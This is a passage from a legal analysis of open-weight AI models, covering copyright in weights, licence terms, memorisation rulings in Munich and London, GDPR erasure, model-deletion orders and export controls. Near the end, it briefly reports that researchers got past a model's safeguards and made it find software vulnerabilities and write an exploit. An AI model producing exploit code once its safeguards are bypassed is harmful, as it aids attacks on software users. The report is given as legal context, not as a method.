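Copyright protects what an author creates. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works that AI alone has made, and the Supreme Court left this rule in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). That case concerned a picture that Stephen Thaler attributed entirely to his software, but the same objection applies to model weights. Training software sets billions of weights by repeating a calculation, and nobody chooses any of their values or knows in advance what they will be.

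Developers have two main arguments that copyright protects model weights. The first is that they choose the training data and design the model, and copyright can protect a creative selection of material, as it does in an anthology. This argument seems weak, because developers mostly choose data for its effect on performance and the finished weights do not display the selection as an anthology does. The second is that US law defines a computer program broadly, as instructions that a computer uses directly or indirectly to bring about a certain result, and weights arguably fit that definition. This argument has to overcome the rule that copyright does not cover methods of operation. No court appears to have decided whether copyright protects weights. UK law may be more generous, since the 1988 copyright act protects some works that have no human author and gives the rights to whoever made the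 necessary arrangements.

This doubt weakens takedown notices. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the sender of a notice identifies the protected work and the infringing file, and declares under penalty of perjury that it has authority to act for the copyright owner. A host that promptly removes the file avoids liability for what its user uploaded. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the file within 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant has sued. An American claimant normally cannot sue until the Copyright Office has accepted or refused registration, so a developer would have to defend its claim to authorship almost at once.

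Few uploaders are likely to file a counter-notice, because it requires a name, an address and consent to a court's jurisdiction. A takedown notice based on a doubtful claim can therefore still work, as Meta's did against the LLaMA download project on GitHub in 2023. The developer has a much better case if the uploader has also copied its program code or documentation, or misused its brand name, but the uploader can remove these and keep the weights online.

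### Secrecy and contracts

A closed developer can rely on trade secrecy instead. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing a model's weights ends their protection. If the weights leak, the owner can still sue the person responsible, but once the weights are generally available, the owner can no longer enforce the secret against others.

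A developer that publishes weights can keep its training data and methods secret. However, US trade secret law permits reverse engineering, so it may not stop people who recover training examples from the published weights, as Barbero and colleagues did, from using them.

A licence can also work as a contract, even if nobody owns copyright in the weights. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while copyright binds everyone. Suppose Ana accepts Meta's terms, downloads a Llama model and reposts it without the terms, and Ben downloads her copy. Meta can sue Ana for breach of contract, but not Ben, because he never agreed to the terms. If Meta owns copyright in the weights, Ben needs its permission to copy them. If it does not, Meta has few legal grounds to stop him.

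Some publishers try to extend the contract to everyone who later receives the model. Google's terms for its Gemma models require anyone who passes on a model or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). If one person leaves it out, the contract no longer reaches later recipients.

Even against Ana, a contract claim may be worth little, because a publisher that gives its model away will struggle to prove a financial loss. US courts may also refuse to enforce a contract that only duplicates copyright. The lyrics site Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, but in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that federal copyright law overrode the claim. Copyright law would probably not override a promise not to use a model for weapons, because that promise restricts something other than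 copying.

### What the licences require

| Licence type | Example | Who may use the model | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | DeepSeek R1 (MIT licence) | Anyone, for any purpose | Keep the copyright notice and the licence text |
| Use-restricted | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (a responsible AI licence) | Anyone, except for listed uses | Impose the same list on everyone who receives the model or a derivative |
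| Commercial threshold | Llama 3.1 | Anyone, but the largest companies must ask Meta | Follow Meta's acceptable-use policy and credit Llama |
| Commercial threshold | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, but large sellers of the model as a service need a separate agreement | Sign that agreement above $20 million a year |

Responsible AI licences restrict how a model is used as well as how it is copied. The Stable Diffusion licence bans using the model to exploit children, spread falsehoods in order to harm people, or give medical advice. The ban on medical advice would apply to a well-meaning clinic as well as a quack. Someone who wants to exploit children already faces far heavier penalties than a licence could impose, so these restrictions probably matter most to companies that have lawyers to review them.

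Companies need Meta's permission to use a model if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released it. This affects a handful of Meta's rivals, and a start-up that passes that number later does not need permission for that version. Meta can end the licence if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that open-source developers have widely criticised the restrictions and Meta's power to revoke the licence. They add that a company can put stricter terms on its future models at any time. A permissive licence gives users more security but leaves the publisher with almost no control.

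Courts have enforced open licences for ordinary software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had reused free model-railway software without the required credit. A US appeals court held that a user who breaks a condition of such a licence can be liable for copyright infringement, which lets the owner seek injunctions as well as damages. This reasoning applies only if the material is protected by copyright. No court appears to have enforced a use restriction or a commercial threshold on open weights, so the legal force of such terms remains untested.

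### How often the terms get lost

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects to see what happens to licences as people build on each other's work. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, restrictive clauses disappeared because the application carried a permissive licence. Some of these cases may be less serious than they look, because a programmer can put an MIT licence on her own code, which downloads a Llama model when someone runs it, without claiming to relicense Llama. Her users could still easily assume that the MIT licence covers the model too.

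Licence labels also change from a model to its derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 162 kinds of licence across about 2 million Hugging Face models, and found that derivatives tended to move away from commercial licences towards permissive or copyleft ones. Copyleft licences require users to share their changes on the same terms. Some models under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence had derivatives labelled MIT, which allows commercial use. An uploader cannot grant rights that the original publisher withheld, so if the original terms are enforceable, such a label misleads later users about what they may do.

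Often there is no licence information to pass on. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from datasets through models to applications. In 91,067 of them (39%), the terms were unknown at an earlier step, but a later step had a definite licence label. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. A company that reads "Apache 2.0" on a model page therefore usually can't check what the developer was entitled to license.

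Even simple permissive terms tend to fail at the source. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked items with permissive labels for the two things such licences normally ask people to preserve:

| Items labelled permissive | Number | Full licence text | Valid copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
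| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Software developers' decades of practice in adding a licence file may explain much of the gap. The omission also affects applications built with the models. One popular model without the licence text is part of 907 applications, whose developers therefore received no text to preserve.

Better tools would solve part of the problem. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found in applications. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that hosts automatically display the licences of a model's ancestors, and that rights holders who need compliance add contracts or gated access. These measures would help honest users but would not stop an uploader who leaves the parent model's name blank.

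### When weights count as a copy

A novelist has a much clearer claim to her book than a developer has to its model's weights, but she must show that the weights contain the book. US law defines a copy as an object that fixes a work by any method, including those invented after the law was passed, if people can perceive the work from it with the help of a machine. An MP3 file is a copy of a song, although it holds only numbers and discards part of the sound. If someone can extract most of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, as Cooper and colleagues did, it is hard to see why the law should treat the model's weights differently.

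Developers answer that a model stores statistical patterns from which it generates new text. That is true of most of what a model learns, but a model that recites a chapter when asked for it by title has clearly kept the text. It is less clear whether a model that needs 50 tokens of the original to produce the next 50 has kept it. Courts need a cut-off, such as a minimum length and a realistic number of attempts, because a model assigns some probability to any sequence of words. If a court treated everything a model could produce as a copy, it would find every book ever written in the model. Courts also have to decide how much of the original a user may supply in the prompt.

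In a draft report of May 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that a model's weights may infringe copyright if the model has memorised substantial protected expression. US courts also have to consider fair use, which permits some copying without a licence and depends partly on whether the copy replaces sales of the original. Cooper warns that showing a work can be extracted from a model does not automatically settle whether the copying is fair use.

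### Munich and London

In November 2025 two European courts ruled within a week of each other. In one case GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simply asking for the lyrics of a named song made the chatbot reproduce large parts of them almost word for word, and the Munich court thought the texts were too long and complex for this to be chance.

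On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) held that memorising song lyrics in a language model was itself an act of copying, separate from displaying them to a user. According to the court's press release in PwC's *LG München*, it did not matter that the model held the lyrics only as probability values. The headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) explain that this is because the weights fix the work physically and people can make it perceptible indirectly.

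OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court accepted this for assembling the training data but not for training the model. OpenAI has appealed. It argues that the ruling misunderstands the technology because models keep no copies that users can simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (April 2026).

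In England, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the open model Stable Diffusion but had dropped its main copyright claims by the end of the trial. Getty could not show that anyone had trained the model in the UK, and Stability agreed to block the prompts that had produced the disputed pictures, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. The block does not affect people who run the downloaded weights themselves.

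Getty's one remaining claim about the model's weights was that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy", which English law forbids businesses to import or deal in. The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and Stable Diffusion had not.

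The Munich ruling against OpenAI and the London ruling for Stability AI conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges had outputs that matched the songs. The London judge had no claim about outputs left to decide and treated the model's weights as storing none of Getty's pictures. An English court could apply the same test to a model that recited a novel and find that the model contained a copy. The courts differ mainly on how far to accept developers' description of their models as learned patterns. The London court accepted Stability's argument on that point, while the Munich court rejected a very similar one from OpenAI.

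The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 (Mondaq, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*), and the appeal was still ongoing on 23 November 2026 (Legal 500, *The Gruffalo Goes To Court*, 2026). If the judges decide that a model can be an infringing copy because its developer copied pictures to make it, even when it has memorised none of them, British companies that use Stable Diffusion could be liable too, provided they knew or had reason to believe that the model infringed. Someone who imports it only for private use at home would not be liable.

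### Rulings in 2026

On 31 July 2026 the Munich court went further in a case against Suno, an American music generator. GEMA prompted Suno with the lyrics, title and style of six songs, but nothing about their melody, harmony or rhythm. The outputs still resembled the originals, so the court concluded that the music came from the model. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

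The court's press release, which the German software company DATEV reprinted, describes two other findings that could affect open models. The court held that offering the model and the application to the public was an infringement in its own right. Suno runs a service, so the ruling does not directly cover a developer that uploads weights, but a German claimant would certainly argue that the two are comparable. The court also held that Suno's training in the United States broke US law, and that fair use did not protect the company because simple prompts produced songs substantially similar to the originals. The judgment is not final, and Suno said it was considering an appeal.

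The judges distinguished their case from two American decisions of 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which had treated training on books as fair use, because users in those cases could not obtain substantial parts of the books. Meta's expert could get no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama, which is consistent with the small share of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* that Cooper and colleagues later found. The rights holders of *Harry Potter* would have had much stronger evidence of memorisation in the same family of models.

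The EU's highest court has not yet ruled. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, gave an opinion in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he thinks the mining exception generally covers training if the developer had lawful access and the owner had not opted out. He also advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. His opinion is not binding and would not settle whether a memorised work is a copy. But it reads the exception more broadly than the Munich court did, which favours developers that respect opt-outs, as the Apertus team does.

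### Destroying a model that people have downloaded

Copyright law provides for the destruction of infringing copies, a remedy that seems suited to memorised text. A US court may order it in its final judgment. In Germany, a rights holder can demand that an infringer destroy unlawful copies it owns or possesses and recall others from distribution. The court must refuse if this would be disproportionate, and it must consider the interests of third parties.

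Claimants have asked for the destruction of models or training data more often than they have obtained it. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contained its articles. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over a library that, according to Mills, held more than 7 million pirated books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require changes to its models. GEMA asked for an injunction, information and damages from Suno.

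A Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing nine song lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI could comply by retraining the model or moving it to a server abroad, although showing the lyrics to German users would still infringe copyright. It can take either step because it controls every copy of the model.

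If the rights holder of *Harry Potter* instead won a similar case against Meta over Llama 3.1 70B, the order would normally bind only Meta and those who knowingly help it. The claimant would have to approach each other group holding copies of the model separately.

| Holder of the weights | What a court could order | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Stop distributing the model, destroy its own copies, pay damages | Meta cannot delete other people's copies |
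| Hugging Face and other hosts | Remove the file once notified | Renamed and altered copies |
| A company that runs the model | Stop using it and destroy its copy | The claimant must find the company and sue it in the right country |
| The publisher of a derivative | The same, if the derivative still contains the text | Someone has to test each derivative |
| A private user | Destroy the copy, at least in principle | Nobody knows who most users are, and exceptions for private copying may apply |

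Recalling the model would add little, since Meta's gate records only some of the people who have it. Legal 500 notes that enforcing a judgment against individuals could be practically impossible because so many people use AI tools, and that claimants prefer to sue developers, who have money to pay. The rights holder would also have trouble persuading a host to remove the model. She could truthfully declare that she owned the novel, but the host would have to judge whether the model's weights contained it, and courts in Munich and London might disagree on that question.

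Proportionality could lead a court to make a harsher order against an open model than a closed one. A closed provider can offer to filter its outputs, and a court may well accept that instead of destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions to train. The publisher of an open model can't make downloaders keep a filter, so the court would have to choose between ordering it to withdraw the model, which stops new downloads from the official page, and letting it continue to distribute the copyrighted text. Damages would probably influence the developer's next model more than destruction would affect this one.

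A developer could limit its exposure by keeping each publisher's work in a separate part of the model, called an expert, as in FlexOlmo. German law exempts lawful parts from destruction if they can be separated from the unlawful ones, so a court might order the destruction of only one expert. With an ordinary model, the developer would have to show that it could remove one novel from the weights and that fine-tuning would not bring it back.

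## Privacy law and orders to delete data or models

Unlike copyright, privacy law gives people rights over information that others write about them, such as a home address or a diagnosis that a model memorised from a stranger's web page. The main privacy statute in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data, which is any information about a person who can be identified. It puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a model's weights contain personal data, the GDPR can apply to publishing, hosting and running them. If they do not, people's rights under the GDPR cover only the training dataset and the model's inputs and outputs.

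### When a model contains personal data

In September 2024 the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), reasoning that the weights may hold personal information in mathematical form and that people can sometimes extract it.

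Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

Because the test protects each person, a model can fail it even if it reveals little of its training data on average. Furukawa and Oprea could recover only a small share of the questions in their fine-tuning data, but if patients had written those questions, that share would have been enough for the model to fail the test.

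The EDPB expects regulators to treat a public model differently from one that only a company's employees can use, because an unknown number of people can attack a public model with unknown methods. It notes that measures affecting outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model. The publisher of open weights therefore can't rely on output filters, as a closed provider partly can.

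A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to document how it chose its sources, removed personal data and tested the model against known attacks. A regulator can find a breach of the GDPR solely because the documents do not convince it. Passing the tests shows only that the model resists the attacks tried. A publisher of open weights cannot recall the model, so it has to judge before release what attackers will be able to do years later. Differential privacy makes that judgment easier, though less so for a person whose details appear in many records.

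Some models fail the test by design, such as the EDPB's example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. The celebrity image models that Civitai deleted would probably fail for the same reason.

### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information had reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The commissioner reasons that a language model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns only how likely such fragments are to follow one another. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The commissioner argues that word fragments and the relationships between them don't identify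 a person or their belongings in this way.

The commissioner also points to the effort required to identify someone. Under the court's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and takes a reasonable amount of time, money and labour. Extracting text from a model takes expertise, and the attacker usually needs the training data to check whether the text is genuine. Attacks that overcome a developer's safeguards may also be illegal in Germany.

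On this view, storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, so a company needs no legal basis to keep one on its server. People can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Customers can lawfully use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully.

The argument from tokens seems weak, because an ordinary text file also stores "Mia Müller" as numbers and clearly contains her name. The argument from effort is better, but it fits open models badly because anyone with the weights can check a suspected passage in a single pass, as Cooper and colleagues did with books, and there are no safeguards to overcome. Mia Müller also doesn't need the training data to recognise her own address. The commissioner may still be right about most people in most models, since models tend not to memorise text that occurs once.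 The EDPB's case-by-case test allows for that, while the Hamburg view leaves no remedy against the weights for the few people whose details a model recites.

Other regulators have moved towards the EDPB's position. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated in July that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim, and consulted until the end of August on how developers should handle it. France's regulator, the CNIL, has published guidance to help developers assess whether their models store personal data, according to iubenda's *DPO Newsletter*.

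The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position. It compares the prompt to a key, and thinks each application should be assessed separately for whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that brings out personal data. A bank could make that assessment for its internal chatbot. The publisher of an open model does not know how people will use it, so in practice it would have to assume they might use almost any prompt.

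### If the training broke the law

Developers often justify training on web data by claiming a legitimate interest, which the GDPR accepts if the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. If a regulator finds that the training had no legal basis, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the erasure of unlawfully used data. According to the EDPB, a regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model. Such an order must be proportionate, so the regulator should consider whether retraining or another remedy would be enough.

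The effect of unlawful training on later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If the model is truly anonymous by the time anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original breach does not make later use unlawful. The regulator can still act against the developer for the training.

If the model contains personal data and another organisation runs it, that organisation is responsible for its own processing. The EDPB expects it to check where the training data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to people whose data was used in training, the more thorough the check should be. Access limits and filters that the organisation cannot bypass count in its favour.

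This is difficult for a company that downloads an open model, because few open models declare their training data and the company can bypass any filter supplied with them. The company can still look for rulings, so a published finding against the developer of a popular open model would put every European company that runs the model on notice. Many of them would probably switch models to avoid the legal risk, even though the regulator could not delete the copies on their servers.

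### Following one erasure request

Suppose Marta, a teacher, discovers that an open-weight model outputs her diagnosis when someone types her name and town. The information comes from an old forum post by a former colleague.

She should first record the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and how often the diagnosis appears. The EDPB suggests that developers accept such claims with enough detail to reproduce them, so that they can try unlearning.

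Marta then asks the developer to erase her data under Article 17 of the GDPR. The right has conditions, but it covers unlawfully processed data. The developer normally has a month to reply. It can quickly delete the post from its training collection and make its own chatbot filter out the diagnosis. Removing the diagnosis from the weights is harder. Unlearning may suppress it, but someone could bring it back by fine-tuning. Retraining without the post would remove it, but few regulators would consider a training run costing millions a proportionate response to one request. The developer will most likely leave the post out of its next model's training data. If it adopts the Hamburg view and refuses to change the weights, Marta can complain to a regulator or go to court.

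A developer that has to erase data it made public must also take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that Marta wants copies erased. It must tell known recipients directly, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The publisher of a gated model can email everyone on its access list. A publisher without such a list can post a notice on the model's page with a link to a corrected version. The notice should not include Marta's name or the prompt, because they would show strangers how to find the diagnosis.

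Marta can also write to Hugging Face, which could remove the file, search for exact copies and identify derivatives whose uploaders named the parent. Its legal duty to do so is less clear. On 2 December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a hosting provider can share responsibility for personal data in advertisements if it decisively influences the processing for its own purposes. Gibson Dunn (2026) notes that such a provider cannot avoid the GDPR by relying on the liability exemption for neutral hosts. Hugging Face might argue that it only stores what users upload, and the case did not concern models. Even if the ruling applied, removing a model used by thousands of companies would be a severe response to one person's request, so Hugging Face would be more likely to ask the publisher for a corrected version.

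Finally, Marta can send the same request to any company that she knows runs a copy, and the company could replace the model or filter its answers. The GDPR does not cover people who use the model for purely personal purposes, nor most companies outside the EU that have no dealings with people there, and their copies will still contain the diagnosis. Privacy International's *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* claimed that AI models cannot uphold people's GDPR rights at all. That is too strong for a closed chatbot, whose provider can at least filter the answer for all users, but it is nearly true of weights that people have already downloaded.

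### Orders to destroy a model

US regulators have ordered companies to delete finished models as well as data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive and unfair business practices. It alleged that Everalbum, the maker of the photo-storage app Ever, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. According to the FTC, the 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos.

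The order covered any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users (Washington Legal Foundation, 2021), so Everalbum could not keep a model even if most of its training data came from elsewhere. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the company had to forfeit the fruits of its deception, and he criticised earlier decisions that had let companies keep such technology (quoted in World Privacy Forum, *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*). Everalbum also had to file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC agreed to publish (MediaPost, *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*). A company could still hide a copy, but it would risk penalties for breaking the order.

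In December 2023 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The company had to stop using such systems for surveillance for five years and delete the images it had collected, along with algorithms built from them. It also had to tell third parties that held these images or algorithms to delete them.

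Both orders depend on the company knowing who holds the model. If Everalbum had published its weights, it could have deleted its own copy, withdrawn the download page and written to any recipients it knew of. The order would not have bound strangers who had downloaded the model, just as a copyright order against a publisher would not. Deletion would also be a much weaker penalty, because the company would lose a model that its competitors could go on using. A regulator that suspects unlawful training therefore gains far more by restricting publication during its investigation than by ordering deletion afterwards.

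### DeepSeek's app and its weights

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 as a chatbot and as downloadable weights. Christakis and Raj (2026) surveyed how regulators responded in *DeepSeek One Year Later*. Italy's regulator, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and, on 30 January, prohibited the company from processing Italian users' data.

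In May 2025, the Berlin regulator asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German app stores or bring its data flows to China into line with the GDPR. When DeepSeek did not comply, the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both kept it available. DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea, where the regulator found that it had sent users' prompts to other companies without the users' consent. DeepSeek suspended downloads of the app there in February 2025, accepted an order to delete the transferred data and resumed service on 28 April.

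In January 2025, South Korea's regulator also ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model built from data it had received unlawfully. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, cites such precedents to explain why DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea.

All these measures against DeepSeek, and most government bans, concerned its service. Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices, and the Czech government banned the public administration from using its services, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). None of the privacy regulators in the survey ordered the company to withdraw or change its weights. Regulators sensibly concentrated on the app, which sends whatever users type to servers in China. Christakis points out that a company that runs R1 on its own computers sends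 DeepSeek nothing.

Several regulators also objected that DeepSeek may have trained on personal data without a legal basis, and running the model locally does not resolve that objection. If the weights contain such data, so does every downloaded copy. A regulator that pursued this would have to decide what to do about the original weights and more than 1,000 R1 derivatives on Hugging Face. Italy's earlier cases give little guidance. Slaughter and May's *To enforce or not AI divides regulators* reports that the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and the maker of the Replika chatbot €5 million, in both cases after suspending access to the service. A regulator cannot suspend downloaded weights in the same way. Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force a year later, but people in Italy could run R1 throughout.

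Two other cases in 2025 concerned how developers of open models obtain their data. In a preliminary ruling in May, a German court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already public and users could object. In April the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into whether X lawfully used Europeans' posts to train the Grok models. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August, while that inquiry was open, so any later order to delete the model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

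### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a companion bill to the Omnibus that amended the AI Act and became law in July 2026. One change would make clear that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. A company that runs an open model might use this to argue that it cannot extract anyone's details. This would be difficult to show, because the company has the weights on its own computers and researchers publish their extraction methods. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this change.

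The bill would also confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI. It would add an exception for health details and other sensitive data that remain in a dataset or model despite efforts to keep them out. A developer that found such data would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to prevent the model from using the data in its outputs and keep the data from third parties. The provider of a closed model could plausibly do this with a filter. The publisher of an open model gives third parties the data along with the weights, so it could not use the exception unless it removed the data before release.

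## Export controls and limits on publication

Export law requires permission in advance, so a government could in principle use it to stop a model's release before anyone has a copy. Privacy regulators usually learn about a problem only after a model is public. But officials wrote export rules mainly for goods and designs that pass from one party to another, and both the United States and China have had trouble applying them to AI models.

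### Why the rules exempt published information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern most commercial exports from the United States. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, where "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing a design abroad can therefore be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that an export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a temporary visa, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to India.

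The EAR do not apply to most information that is already public. Section 734.7 counts unclassified technology or software as published when anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library or on an open website. An engineer who needs a licence to email a design to a foreign customer can therefore usually post it publicly without a licence. The Harvard essay connects the exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The exemption is also practical, because requiring a licence for something anyone can download would burden honest exporters without stopping others from getting it.

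Weights on an open Hugging Face page fit this definition well. Gated weights fit it less well because the publisher can refuse applicants and the licence may limit redistribution, so a regulator could argue that they are not published.

### The control on closed weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to BIS's list of controlled items, under a new entry numbered 4E091. An operation is one addition or multiplication, and the total is a rough measure of the computing power used to train a model.

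The entry excluded open weights because BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. The entry also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each more powerful open release would have narrowed the control on closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the rule left most open-source development outside the export control system. A developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one foreign company could have lawfully published them to the whole world, although few companies would give away their main product to get around a licence.

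On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. At that point it had only said that it would not enforce the rule, although many accounts treat the announcement as the end of 4E091. BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026 as part of a new regulation on data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold of 10²⁶ operations still appears in a 2025 California safety law and in China's own draft.

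### When access counted as an export

In June 2026 the US government tried to control a closed model without adding it to the export control list. Anthropic had released the model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small group of cybersecurity partners, had fewer. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

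The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. When Anthropic ran its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in this finding. If it is correct, the order did not keep the ability from anyone, particularly since Moonshot usually publishes its models' weights.

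The legal question was whether Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner typed a prompt and got an answer. Such a user never receives the weights or the source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The Commerce Department could reply that users can distil the model from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this to laboriously reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though such reconstruction is possible.

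Another theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would support a ban on certain answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole. Lawfare notes that, under this theory, a blanket ban would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked. The Commerce Department also cited a section on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although its order covered foreign nationals from every country.

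The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Three days later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew all the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick reports of serious attempts to get around safeguards.

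The controls lasted 18 days, so whether access is an export remains unsettled. The answer matters less for open models. According to the Harvard essay, giving someone a model's weights is probably a release of technology, but weights that are already public are exempt. The government could therefore use export controls to shut down a closed model within hours, but not an open model of equal ability.

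### China's draft catalogue

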